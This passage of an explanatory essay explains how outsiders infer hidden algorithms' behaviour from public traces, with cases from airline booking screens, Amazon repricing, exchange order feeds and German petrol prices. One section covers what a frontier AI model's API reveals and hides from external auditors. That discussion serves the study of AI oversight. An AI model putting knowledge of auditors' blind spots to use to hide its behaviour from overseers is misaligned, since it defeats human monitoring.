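# Inferring how hidden algorithms behave from public traces, and whether this could monitor frontier AI

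## What outsiders can see of a hidden algorithm

Outside inference means working out how an algorithm behaves from the records it leaves in public, without access to its code or settings. Regulators, rival firms, journalists and academics have applied it to trading programs, price-setting software, social media feeds and, more recently, AI models that companies offer online. One of the earliest cases involved airline tickets.

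American Airlines launched SABRE, a computer system for booking flights, in 1960, and by the mid-1970s travel agents across the United States were using it. It listed other airlines' flights alongside American's. American's employees learned that agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen, and a group inside the company practised what it called "screen science", picking ranking criteria that favoured American's flights (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, *Auditing Algorithms*, 2014). Competitors noticed that their flights were consistently missing from the search results and compiled data on the pattern, according to the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026).

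The bias could be subtle. In *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B* (1985), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit gave a hypothetical example from United's rival system. A customer wants to fly from Denver to New York around noon. Frontier has a flight at 12:00 and United has an identical one at 12:25. If the system adds a 30-minute penalty to competitors' flights, it ranks Frontier's as though it left at 12:30, and United's comes first. The true departure times still appear, so an alert agent is not fooled. But the screen had room for only eight flights, and a few such adjustments could push a convenient flight onto the next screen, which many agents never opened. A single search would prove little about this bias, so a rival needed to run many.

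In 1982, after complaints from travel agents and airlines had reached Congress, the Civil Aeronautics Board (then the industry's regulator) and the Justice Department began to investigate. American's president, Robert Crandall, acknowledged the bias, calling the preferential display of American's flights "the competitive raison d'etre for having created the system". Sandvig and colleagues write that he said this in testimony before Congress, while HASTAC's *Auditing AI* (2026) says he was testifying before the Board. The Board's new rules, which took effect in November 1984, banned biased displays and required the owners of such systems to tell anyone who asked which criteria ordered the flights and how each was weighted.

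A *public trace* is a record of a system's behaviour that someone outside the operator can lawfully obtain, such as a screen in a travel agent's office, a price on a website, an order message from an exchange or a chatbot's reply. *Passive observation* means reading records that the system produces anyway. In an *active probe*, researchers send the system chosen inputs and record its outputs. In the SABRE case, an airline would have been probing if it had asked an agent to repeat the Denver search for every departure time of the day. Where a system treats users differently, researchers often probe it with *test accounts*, also called sock puppets, which imitate users, and record how the system treats each one.

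*Ground truth* is what the hidden system actually did, as known from inside records, a confession, released code or the design of an experiment. Crandall's testimony provided ground truth on the main point, that American meant to favour itself. A *reference* is a known copy or past record of the system that the researcher compares with its present behaviour.

### Five conclusions and one shop

An outsider may try to infer five things about a hidden algorithm, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest: that one is at work (*presence*), which one it is (*identity*), that it has changed (*change*), how it maps inputs to outputs (*rule*), and what it is meant to achieve (*aim*). In an invented example, an online shop sells a desk lamp, and a researcher records its price every minute, along with rival shops' prices for the same lamp.

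Timestamped prices are enough to show that this shop uses an algorithm. The price changes forty times a day, including at night and on holidays, and nearly always within two minutes of a change at a rival, and no clerk works that way. But a lack of such changes wouldn't rule out an algorithm, since a shop whose software reset prices once a week would look much like a shop with a manager.

Many shops rent their pricing software. Suppose a researcher wants to identify which vendor's program a shop uses, and the shop's prices always end in a 7. To attribute this pattern to vendor A, the researcher needs price histories from shops known to use A's program and from shops known to use B's and C's. If all three programs round to a 7, the pattern doesn't help identify the vendor.

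In March the lamp's price rises from about £30 to about £34. The shop may have new software, or the same software may be responding as before to the closure of the cheapest rival. To establish that the software changed, the researcher has to compare how the shop responded when a rival cut its price by £1 in February with how it responds to the same cut in April.

Some weeks later, the researcher finds that the shop's price fits a formula of 2% less than its cheapest rival. The owner may also have set a floor of £20, which would take effect only when the cheapest rival dropped below about £20.41. Rivals charged between £25 and £40 the whole time, so passive observation under those conditions can't reveal the floor. An active probe could reveal it if a cooperative seller offered the lamp at £15 for an hour and the shop's price stopped falling at £20. The rule could also depend on who is looking.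 To check that, the researcher needs test accounts that differ only in one respect, such as the delivery address.

A researcher also can't tell from these prices why the owner uses 2%. The owner may want to win sales, clear the stock before a lease runs out, or show rivals that discounting is unprofitable, or may have left the vendor's default setting unchanged without thinking about it. The prices would be the same in all four cases. Strategies that leave the same traces are *observationally equivalent*, and collecting more of those traces will not distinguish them. The researcher must find a circumstance in which the aims call for different prices, such as when the cheapest rival sells out and there is no longer a sale to win from it, or get another kind of evidence, such as an email or testimony.

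Something close to this happened on Amazon in 2011. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Michael Eisen describes finding two sellers who each wanted more than a million dollars for an out-of-print biology book. He worked out their pricing rules by reloading the page over several days. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the seller bordeebook, and some hours later bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. The two factors multiply to about 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27% a day. They peaked above $23 million, then profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed, to $134.97. A crude test for change would have flagged both sellers, but $134.97 is again 1.27059 times $106.23, so bordeebook was still using the same rule.

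Eisen found it harder to explain why bordeebook would keep its price above profnath's. His preferred explanation was that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, with the markup covering the cost. The prices fit this explanation, but they also fit another he considered, that bordeebook's long record of good ratings might let it charge extra.

The difference between an algorithm's rule and its purpose matters more when the pattern looks like discrimination. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney of Harvard tested 2,184 racially associated names in searches that carried Google ads, and found ads suggesting an arrest record far more often with Black-sounding names. Stanford HAI's *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI* (2022) points out that Google might have targeted those names deliberately, or users might have searched for them and clicked on arrest-related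 sites more often. Although the pattern was clear, it was not enough to tell which explanation was right.

Even when a ranking rule is public, the intent behind its results can be disputed. After 1984 anyone could ask for SABRE's ranking criteria, which gave heavy weight to short flight times. In June 1986 Delta accused American of feeding SABRE a "sham" timetable with faster flights than American intended to operate, which would move those flights higher on the screen. American denied keeping two timetables, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Delta Claims Bias in American's Booking System* (1986).

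### False alarms and power

A test for any of these conclusions can flag an innocent case or miss a guilty one. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of innocent cases it flags, and its *power* is the share of guilty cases it flags.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 shops secretly switched software last month, and a test for change has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%. The test flags 16 of the 20 shops that switched and 49 of the 980 that did not. About three quarters of the 65 flagged shops are therefore false alarms, even though the test's error rates seem respectable. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more switchers. If it lowers the false-alarm rate to 1% and the power to 50%, the test flags about 20 shops, half of them wrongly, and misses 10 of the switchers. Continuous monitoring adds more false alarms. Running the 5% test every day on a single shop that never changed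 would produce about 18 a year.

A test's *null hypothesis* is the hypothesis it is designed to reject, usually that the suspected thing is not happening. Here it would be that the shop runs the same program as last month, and the false-alarm rate is how often the test rejects that hypothesis when it is true. If the test has low power, failing to reject the hypothesis is only weak evidence that the program is unchanged, because the test would rarely reject it even if the program had changed.

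The null hypothesis may also have to cover more than one configuration. If the owner may choose any discount between 1% and 5%, then "the shop is behaving properly" is a *composite null hypothesis*, meaning that it includes every configuration in that range. A test that compares the shop only with its own behaviour last month will flag an owner who raised the discount from 2% to 3%, even though the owner was free to do so.

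### Types of audit

Researchers call a planned test of a hidden system an audit. Metaxa notes that a company under a financial audit has to hand over its data, while AI auditors typically work from outside, without the company's consent or cooperation. AI auditors took their method from social science. In the 1970s, economists at the US housing department developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination by landlords, and later researchers sent employers matched résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, such as Emily or Lakisha. Those studies estimated how common discrimination was across many people, whereas an audit of an algorithm usually targets one company, which has good reason to resist.

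Sandvig and colleagues distinguished five designs.

| Design | What the researcher does | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the algorithm itself | Companies keep code secret, and complex code is hard to interpret without its data |
| User survey | Asks users what they saw, or collects their saved results | Memory is unreliable, and without random assignment causes stay unclear |
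| Scraping | Sends repeated automated requests and saves the results | No random assignment; possible breach of terms of service or computer-crime law |
| Test accounts | Runs programs that pose as users and differ in chosen traits | Feeds false data to the platform; similar legal risks |
| Crowdsourcing | Recruits people, paid or volunteer, to act as testers | Cost |

They thought crowdsourcing was the most promising method and had doubts about code audits. Publishing an algorithm's code may not settle what it does. After Reddit published part of its ranking algorithm, expert programmers still disagreed in public about what that part did, and some resorted to feeding it data and looking at the output.

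The labels vary by author. Consumer Reports' *Opening Black Boxes* uses "crowdsourced audit" for collecting records of volunteers' ordinary use, but Sandvig and colleagues group that method with user surveys. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, lists six methods for regulators, adding an audit through an API to the other five.

### What an AI model's API shows and hides

An API lets programs send requests to a system that stays on the provider's machines. Outsiders can use many of the most capable AI models, called frontier models, only through an API or the provider's own apps, so the contents of an API response largely determine what an outside auditor can examine.

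The user mainly sees the text of the reply. OpenAI's *Get a model response* shows that it comes with an identifier, the time of creation and a status. The response also includes counts of the tokens used (a token is a word or a piece of one) and a model name, such as OpenAI's example "gpt-6.2-astra". Some interfaces also give token probabilities on request. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026) describes an option that returns the most likely tokens at each position with their log probabilities. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97 as the next token, the user sees its natural logarithm, about −0.03, along with the log probabilities of the next most likely tokens. These figures are much finer evidence than the word alone, because the probability can change while the word stays the same. Users can also time the reply themselves.

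OpenAI's *Create a model response* offers the model's intermediate reasoning tokens only in encrypted form, so that the user can send them back in later turns of a conversation.

Users do not see the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. They also do not see any system prompt the provider has placed before their text, or the routing, meaning which model or copy of a model handled the request. The provider chooses the model name, and nothing in the response proves that the name refers to the same weights from one week to the next. Other users' traffic is also hidden, so an auditor who sends ten thousand requests learns only how the service treats those requests.

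*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts such arrangements by how much the auditor gets. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, in which the paper includes token probabilities. White-box access opens the whole system, including the weights. Outside-the-box access covers documents, training data, code and deployment details. One of the paper's objections to black-box access is that it prevents the auditor from studying a system's parts separately. If a request fails, the model may have declined it or a separate filter may have stopped it. OpenAI's interface helps somewhat, because a response can include a note that a content filter cut it short, or an error code for a particular policy. The auditor must then rely on the provider's account of which part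 acted. There are also mathematical limits to what an auditor can learn from queries alone, however many they send.

Internal deployments are even harder to observe. Outsiders can't query a model that a company runs only for its own staff, and the public API yields no trace of it.

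## Reading trading algorithms from exchange order records

Stock exchanges publish most of the orders they receive, without the senders' names, whereas a user of an AI company's API sees only their own traffic. Financial economists have used these exchange records to study trading programs they cannot inspect. In a few cases, an exchange has also told them who sent the orders so that they could check their inferences.

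On an electronic exchange, a trader sends an order to buy or sell a number of shares at a stated price or better. If nobody will trade at that price, the order waits in the *order book* until another trader accepts it or the sender cancels it. The highest waiting offer to buy is the *bid*, and the lowest waiting offer to sell is the *ask*.

*Low-latency trading* (Hasbrouck and Saar, 2013) uses NASDAQ's TotalView-ITCH feed, which anyone can buy. The feed is a stream of messages, timed to the millisecond in the paper's samples from October 2007 and June 2008. Messages report new visible orders, cancellations of visible orders, and executions of visible or hidden orders. A reference number links each order to its later cancellation or execution. The feed contains no trader names or account numbers, and hidden orders appear only if they trade. For the median stock in the 2007 sample, NASDAQ published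 about 26,900 new orders and 24,000 cancellations a day, but incoming orders led to a trade only about 2,500 times.

When someone improved the bid or ask, the fastest responses came 2 to 3 milliseconds later, a sign of automation, since human reactions take about 200. The timing of messages within each second also showed signs of a slower kind of program. Messages peaked 10 to 30 milliseconds after the second began and again at around 150, whereas messages arriving at random would be spread evenly, with about 0.1% in each millisecond. Hasbrouck and Saar attribute these peaks to *agency algorithms*, which split an investor's large order into small pieces. They think these algorithms were checking the market once a second. NASDAQ officials told them that the exchange's own systems did not cause the pattern.

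### Strategic runs

A program that wants to change its price often cancels its order and sends another. The new order gets a new reference number, so the feed does not show that the two belong together. Hasbrouck and Saar inferred the link from timing, direction and size:

1. Take the first new order of the day in a stock and use its reference number to find its cancellation or execution.
2. After a cancellation, look for a new order in the same direction and for the same number of shares within 100 milliseconds. If there is one, assume the same program sent it. An immediate trade of the same size and direction also counts, because the program may have resent the order at a price that someone would accept.
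3. Follow the chain until it ends. This is a *strategic run*. Mark its messages so that no other run can use them, and start again from the next unmarked order.
4. Keep only runs of 10 or more messages.
5. For each ten-minute interval, add up the share of the interval during which each run was active.

The 100-millisecond limit applies only to the gap between a cancellation and the next order. An order can wait for minutes before its sender cancels it. Hasbrouck and Saar explain in *Strategic Runs FAQ* that a fast program gains nothing by revising an order when the market hasn't changed, and that the revised order would lose its place in the queue.

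Some links must be wrong, since two unrelated traders can easily trade 100 shares in the same direction within a tenth of a second. But about half of the gaps were one millisecond or less, and fewer than 10% were longer than 40 milliseconds. The ten-message minimum also helps, because an accidental run that long would require a coincidence at every link. In October 2007, these longer runs were about a quarter of all runs but contained two thirds of the linked messages.

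One run in the shares of ADC Telecommunications began shortly after 9:57 on 2 October 2007. A program offered 100 shares at $20.18, cancelled the offer 30 milliseconds later, offered them at $20.13 after another 2 milliseconds, and cancelled again 10 milliseconds after that. It carried on like this for 142 messages, and the ask moved back and forth between $20.13 and $20.14. Hasbrouck and Saar put the length of the run at 78.5 seconds, so it adds 78.5/600, or about 0.13, to the total for its ten-minute interval. A run that lasted the whole interval would add 1. The total is therefore the average number of long runs in progress during the interval.

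Because of the weighting, mistaking two successive programs for one barely changes the measure. If the 142 messages really came from two programs, one that sent the first 48 and another that sent the rest starting 5 milliseconds later, the interval's total would change by less than 0.00001. This helps in measuring how much fast trading there is, but it also means the measure can't be used to count the programs.

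### Checks against the exchange's labels

NASDAQ gave researchers a dataset of trades in 120 stocks and labelled 26 firms in it as high-frequency traders, which trade for themselves and depend on speed. Hasbrouck and Saar compared their measure with those firms' trading in 60 of the stocks, for every ten-minute interval of June 2008. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was about 0.81. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, was about 0.65. So the measure was better at ranking intervals by the amount of high-frequency trading than at estimating the amount.

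The labels were imperfect ground truth. NASDAQ chose the firms partly from its knowledge of how they traded, and it left out the trading desks of large banks. The dataset also covered only completed trades, although most orders from high-frequency firms never result in a trade. The measure can wrongly include a fast agency algorithm, and it can miss a firm that trades only against other people's waiting orders.

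India's National Stock Exchange supplied better labels. It records whether each message came through its system for algorithmic orders and whether the sender was trading for itself or for a client. *Identifying High Frequency Trading activity without proprietary data* (Chakrabarty, Comerton-Forde and Pascual, 2022) used these flags to test nine public measures, including strategic runs. Each measure was calculated twice, once from all messages and once from those of high-frequency traders alone. The Pearson correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.98. Part of this agreement arises because high-frequency traders' messages appear in both versions and made up roughly 70% of the total. In an average minute, they sent about 654 messages per stock, while clients' algorithms sent 204 and everyone else sent 56.

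A harder test removed the part of high-frequency activity that rose and fell with the other groups' activity. Of the nine measures, strategic runs tracked the remainder best, and they explained 1% or less of the activity specific to the other two groups. This is the strongest evidence that the method isolates a particular kind of trader. The exchange's flags did not identify individual accounts, so the test could not distinguish one firm from another.

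*Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues, 2026) examined five older public measures, such as the number of messages and the ratio of quoted to traded shares, but not strategic runs. The five measures were fairly good at showing which stocks attracted high-frequency traders, but much weaker at tracking changes in high-frequency trading within one stock. Hasbrouck and Saar's correlations pool all 60 stocks, so differences between stocks may account for some of their strength.

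Ibikunle and colleagues instead trained a model to predict NASDAQ's labels from 24 public variables, including volume and spreads. They trained it on the first half of 2009 and tested it on the second half, where it outperformed the older measures at both tasks. They then applied the method to 8,314 US stocks from 2010 to 2023, a period for which they had no American labels. Two pieces of evidence suggest the estimates remained accurate. In Paris, where they had later labels, a model trained on 2009 data predicted high-frequency trading as accurately in 2017 as in 2010. In the United States, the estimates fell after one exchange introduced a delay to discourage fast trading, and rose after another sped up its data feed.

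### Telling two algorithms apart

*Extracting information from the signature of a financial data stream* (Gyurkó, Lyons and colleagues, 2014) tried to identify a particular algorithm, whereas the studies above all measure a category of trading. An execution team trading futures on the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had two algorithms, A and B, for carrying out large orders, and picked one at random for each order. The random choice matters because, if the team had saved A for quiet days, a classifier could have succeeded just by recognising quiet days.

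The classifier used the best bid and ask, the number of contracts waiting at each, and the running total of contracts traded by everyone in the market, from the start of each large order until it was complete. Its data did not include the smaller orders that A or B sent along the way. The large orders consisted of 453 buy orders and 346 sell orders, each for between 5 and 100 contracts.

To turn each stretch of market data into numbers, Gyurkó and colleagues used a *path signature*, a list that summarises how several quantities moved together and in what order. Take two quantities, the time elapsed and the volume traded so far, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The first entries in the signature give the total change in each, which is 1 for every order and so tells the classifier nothing. The next entries can be combined into a signed area between the path and the straight line joining its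 ends:

$$A = \frac{1}{2}\left(\int t\,dv - \int v\,dt\right)$$

Here *t* is time and *v* is volume. *A* is +½ if all the trading happens at the very end and −½ if it all happens at the very start. It is 0 if trading is steady, bunched in the middle, or split equally between the start and the end, so telling those three patterns apart requires entries from the next level of the signature. In general, each further level captures finer detail about the sequence in which the variables moved.

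Gyurkó and colleagues tracked six quantities and went up to the fourth level, which gives more than 1,500 numbers per order, many of them redundant. They had only about 340 buy orders to learn from at a time, so they used a form of regression that discards most of its inputs. They trained it on a random three quarters of the orders, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 50 times.

| | Buy orders | Sell orders |
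|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy on the orders used for training | 83.3% | 79.5% |
| Median accuracy on new orders | 64.4% | 58.4% |
| Benchmark from shuffled labels | 57.2% | 56.8% |

To set the benchmark, they shuffled the A and B labels 50 times, so that there was nothing real to learn, and took the 95th percentile of the resulting accuracies. This is stricter than the 50% expected from a coin toss. The result for buy orders is well above the benchmark. The result for sell orders is marginal, and more than a quarter of the individual splits fell below the benchmark. The 50 splits also reuse the same orders, so they are not independent.

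The experiment shows that two programs with the same job can leave slightly different traces in public prices and volumes. But to read those traces, the researchers needed private information: the start and end of each order, and hundreds of correctly labeled past orders. They also knew that there were only two candidates. A classifier trained on A and B would assign an order from a third algorithm to one of them.

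An accuracy of 64% per order could still be useful to someone who saw many orders from the same source. If the errors were independent and equally common for both algorithms, a majority vote over 25 buy orders would be right about 93% of the time. But an anonymous feed does not show which orders came from the same source.

### Sorting orders without labels

Researchers without labelled examples can group similar orders together. *ClusterLOB* (Zhang, Cucuringu and colleagues, 2025) did this with a year of NASDAQ messages for 15 stocks. It described each order by six features, such as the volume already waiting at its price and the time since the midpoint between bid and ask last moved, then used the K-means++ algorithm to sort the orders into three groups. The paper interprets these groups as the work of directional traders, who bet on where the price is going, opportunistic traders, who react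 to short-lived chances, and market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell.

They chose three groups, and K-means++ returns as many groups as its user requests. They then named the group whose net buying correlated best with price changes in the same half hour "directional", the group whose net buying correlated best with the price change over the rest of the day "opportunistic", and the remaining group "market-making". This procedure would produce the same three names from almost any set of orders.

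Zhang and colleagues tested the groups by using them to trade. For the stocks with the widest spreads relative to the minimum price step, a strategy that followed the opportunistic group had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 1.34 in the second half of 2021. Two versions that used all orders together had ratios of 0.60 and −0.78. The groups also had similar characteristics in both halves of the year. The sorting therefore probably reflects real differences between orders, but profit isn't evidence about who sent them, and one firm's orders could fall into all three groups.

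Trader types may not be so tidy. *Statistical predictions of trading strategies in electronic markets* (Cartea and colleagues, 2025) used messages from Euronext Amsterdam that identified the exchange member and the algorithm behind each order. Algorithms registered as liquidity providers, whose role is close to market making, showed the widest range of behaviour of any category.

### Records that identify the sender

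Order records are easier to interpret when they include a code for each exchange member, though one code can cover several strategies. *Correlations and clustering in the trading of members of the London Stock Exchange* (Zovko and Farmer, 2007) uses 32 months of orders with anonymous member codes to determine whether each member was a net buyer or net seller in each hour. In trades arranged by telephone, members fell into two groups that tended to trade in opposite directions. For Vodafone shares, the smaller group had no more than about 15 members but handled half the volume, which suggests that they were dealers serving everyone else. A large bank's code, however, covers both its own strategies and those of its clients. In the order data behind *Intraday Forecasting Ability and Liquidity Provision of Institutional Traders* (2026), clients accounted for almost half of all trading and could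 be removed only by using a separate field on each order.

The London exchange scrambled its members' codes every month for privacy, but Zovko and Farmer found a way to link the more active members' codes from one month to the next. If code 2331 placed an order on the 31st and code 4142 cancelled it on the 1st, both codes belonged to the same member. The exchange said it did not mind, and later gave them what they needed to unscramble the rest.

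Some behaviour leaves no public trace. In *latency arbitrage*, when the price of a share changes on one exchange, fast firms race to trade against outdated offers on another before their owners can cancel them. The public feed contains the winner's trade but not the losers' failed attempts, so a trade that beat five rivals looks the same as one that nobody contested. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained the failed messages because Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to request them from the London Stock Exchange. Their data contained 2.2 billion messages, with user codes, from 43 trading days in 2015.

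They counted a race when at least two users tried, at almost the same moment, to trade against or cancel offers in the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the book, and some succeeded while others failed. The average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of the races. Earlier researchers could estimate the profits from particular arbitrage trades but had no direct count of races.

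Some blockchain markets now make such records public. Hyperliquid, an exchange for a type of cryptocurrency derivative, releases every order, cancellation, rejection and trade with the sender's wallet address. For *Public Trader Identity*, Zhai (2026) collected 17.1 billion messages from July 2026, with trades from 147,113 wallets. Zhai scored the more active wallets by how far the price moved in their favour in the ten seconds after they traded. Wallets that ranked high in one ten-day period tended to rank high in the next, with a rank correlation of 0.52. Adding the current activity of the top tenth to a forecast of one-second price changes raised the share of variation it explained from 10.9% to 12.3%. None of 200 comparison groups of similarly active wallets improved the forecast as much.

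The addresses also fill one of the gaps in the FTSE experiment. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (2026) points out that when a trader on Hyperliquid splits a large order into pieces, every piece carries the same address, so others can spot the larger order before it is complete. But one person may control several wallets, and several people may share one. The score also can't be used to tell what kind of trader is behind a wallet, because the same orders would get the same score whether a person, a conventional program or a language model had placed them.

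Blockchain records can also be used to check inferences made from a less detailed feed. Polymarket, where people bet on future events, streams changes to its order book, but those updates don't show whether the buyer or the seller started a trade. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) compares the side inferred from the updates with the side recorded on the blockchain. The two matched about 62% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Polymarket's separate stream of trade reports might give more accurate results, but the study did not test it.

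### Which conclusions the records support

Order records are good evidence that an algorithm is trading, because no human responds in 3 milliseconds. An outsider can use them mainly to identify a category of trader, such as high-frequency traders. To identify one algorithm among known candidates, the outsider also needs labelled examples and some way of knowing which orders came from the same source.

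Changes in trading behavior are much easier to detect across a whole market than in one trader. For example, Ibikunle and colleagues' estimates fell after an exchange slowed trading down. But when Zhai scored the same wallets separately on odd and even days within a ten-day period, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.5. A drop in a wallet's score may therefore reflect a change in strategy or just short-term variation.

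Order records show only part of an algorithm's rule. In another episode in ADC Telecommunications shares, Hasbrouck and Saar saw what looked like two programs competing for the best bid, one with orders for 100 shares and the other for 300. Each raised its price by a cent to get ahead and backed off when the other cancelled. This record covers about 72 seconds of a calm morning, so we can't tell from it what either program would have done in a crash. Using algorithm codes, Cartea and colleagues reliably predicted the direction, price and size of orders they had not used to fit their models.

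An algorithm's purpose mostly can't be inferred from its order records. Hasbrouck and Saar suggest that the program behind the 142 messages may have been designed to provoke reactions from other algorithms, but a program with a faulty pricing formula could have sent the same messages.

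## Reading pricing algorithms from posted prices

Posted prices give less detail than an exchange's order feed, since they show no cancelled orders and usually no sales. But they come with the seller's name, so a researcher can follow one seller for months, which an anonymous feed rarely allows. Two large studies, one of Amazon sellers and one of German petrol stations, used posted prices to infer who was pricing by algorithm. Neither study had a list of the firms that actually used pricing software.

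### Sellers who track a rival's price on Amazon

*An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2016) looked for Amazon sellers whose prices followed someone else's. Many products on Amazon have several sellers, often including Amazon itself. One offer appears in the *Buy Box*, the panel with the purchase button, and the rest are listed on a separate page. About 82% of sales went through the Buy Box at the time of the study.

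Chen and colleagues first had to decide how often to collect prices. They recorded the prices of five products every minute for three days, and 40% of price changes came within a minute of the previous one. But old prices kept briefly reappearing, which suggested that Amazon's servers were out of sync. To check, they opened a seller account, listed some products and changed the prices at known times. Customers who saw an outdated price could not add the item to the basket. They concluded that most of the rapid changes were artefacts, and collected pages every 25 minutes.

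The first crawl ran from September to December 2014 and covered 837 best-selling products. The second ran for six weeks in August and September 2015 and covered 1,000. Because some products appeared in both, the total was 1,641. The detection method had four steps:

1. Take one seller and one product, and list the seller's price, including the cheapest shipping, at each snapshot.
2. From the other sellers' offers, build three series of target prices: the lowest, the second lowest and Amazon's own. Leave out the seller being examined, who would otherwise match the lowest price by definition whenever they were the cheapest.
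3. Compute the Spearman correlation between the seller's prices and each target. Keep the seller if a correlation is at least 0.7, with a p-value of 0.05 or less.
4. Drop the seller if they changed the product's price fewer than 20 times.

This flagged 543 sellers, 2.4% of all sellers in the data but 38% of those who had changed some product's price at least 20 times. Lowering the minimum to 10 changes would have flagged 918.

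Chen and colleagues could not confirm which sellers used repricing software, so they checked whether the flagged sellers behaved as its users might. Of those who tracked the lowest price, 70% stayed within a dollar of it. Of those who tracked Amazon's price, only 40% stayed within a dollar, and some charged 15–30% more than Amazon. That markup fits the commission of about 15% that Amazon takes from independent sellers in most categories, although a person setting prices by hand with the same costs would add the same markup. Flagged sellers also had far more customer feedback and typically kept a product on sale for 30 days, versus 15 days for other sellers. This suggests that they were established businesses, which is weaker evidence that they used software.

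The method can flag the wrong seller because correlation doesn't show who is following whom. Suppose a seller reprices a toaster by hand 25 times, and a rival's program undercuts her by a cent each time. Her price then correlates almost perfectly with the lowest competing offer, which is the program's, so the method flags both sellers. Two sellers' prices could also move together because they share a wholesaler. The significance test does little to prevent these errors, since it assumes that observations are independent, but successive snapshots of a price mostly repeat each other.

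The method also misses software that responds to stock levels or demand but not to rivals. Nobody knows how common either error was. Chen and colleagues published their data, their code and the list of flagged sellers, so someone with internal records could find out.

### Breaks in German petrol prices

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a government unit, which passes the prices on to apps for drivers. According to the trade press, machine-learning pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used the price records to infer which stations had adopted the software and how their margins changed. The study compared each station with its own past to detect changes in its behaviour.

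Two of the four authors, Clark and Ershov (2023), in a shorter article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe the version that the journal accepted. It used four markers of algorithmic pricing:

- the number of price changes a day
- the speed of response to a competitor's price change
- the response to shocks in the price of crude oil
- the response to shocks in the local weather

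For each marker, the researchers searched for the week in which a station's behaviour most likely changed. For every week in a long window, they calculated an *F-statistic*, which measures how much better a model fits the data if it allows the station's behaviour to differ before and after that week. The week with the highest F-statistic was the best candidate for a break. If the best candidates for at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. For example, a station that began changing prices more often in mid-June 2017 and responding faster to rivals in early July would count. If the faster responses had begun in October, it would not count unless another pair of markers matched.

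About 20% of stations met this standard. That figure means little without the dates of the breaks, because every series has a week with the highest F-statistic, even if nothing happened. If a station's four best weeks fell at random over two years, there would be about a 40% chance that at least two were within four weeks of each other. A researcher therefore needs to discard weak breaks or show that the breaks cluster at a meaningful time. Most of the breaks here came in the summer of 2017, when vendors were promoting the software.

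A good manager might make a station both more likely to buy the software and more profitable without it, so comparing the margins of adopters and other stations would not isolate the software's effect. The researchers therefore used an *instrumental variable*, something that influences whether a station adopts but affects its margin in no other way. They chose adoption by the brand's headquarters, which could subsidise the software or train staff to use it. They couldn't observe that decision either, so they used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted. The estimate then relies only on differences in adoption explained by the brand, and leaves out those due to the individual manager.

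On this basis, adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. The effect was concentrated in stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40%, according to Clark and Ershov. A notice for a 2024 webinar by Ershov, published by MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gives this last figure as 30%.

The estimated average effect changed across earlier drafts. In July 2020, Assad and colleagues estimated it at 12%, measuring margins against the price of crude oil. Two months later, they measured margins against regional wholesale prices and found 9%. The January 2021 draft kept the 9% estimate but reported a larger effect in markets with two stations.

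| Version | Markers | Longest gap allowed between breaks | Stations flagged | Average rise in margins | Rise where all local stations adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 3 | 8 weeks | about 30% | 12% | nearly 30% |
| September 2020 | 3 | 8 weeks | about 30% | 9% | 28% |
| January 2021 | 3 | 4 weeks | about 30% | 9% | 38% |
| Accepted version | 4 | 4 weeks | about 20% | about 15% | almost 40% |

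The last column covers markets with two stations in the drafts, and two or three in the accepted version. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a different instrument, the quality of local broadband, gave estimates about five times as large in the September 2020 draft. The pattern is more consistent. In every draft, margins did not change in two-station markets where only one station adopted.

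It is less clear that software caused the pattern. The instrument is built from the same breaks as the measure of adoption. If a brand's headquarters had told its stations to reprice more often in 2017 without buying any software, those stations would have shown breaks together, and the method would have counted the whole brand as adopters. The 2020 drafts also raise the possibility that a station looked like an adopter only because it was reacting to a rival's new software. The researchers replied that in many two-station markets they had flagged only one station.

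### Recovering the rule

Vendors' advertisements help narrow down what a seller's pricing software might be doing. *Pricing algorithms out of the box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2024) catalogues 185 repricing tools from 130 firms, using the vendors' own descriptions. Many apply fixed rules. With Prisync, for example, a seller can set its price €5 above the cheapest competitor's, as long as the price stays at least €5 above cost. Other tools undercut rivals by a set amount and "reset" to a high price at regular intervals. Self-learning tools instead experiment with prices and adjust to the results.

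Suppose a researcher suspects that a kettle seller uses an undercut-and-reset rule, and has ten days of prices for the seller and its only rival. The seller changed its price 200 times. The researcher compares each new price with the rival's price at that moment. In 190 cases, the new price is one penny lower, which is the undercutting step. The other ten changes all happened at 2 a.m. and set the price to £45 whatever the rival was charging, which is the reset.

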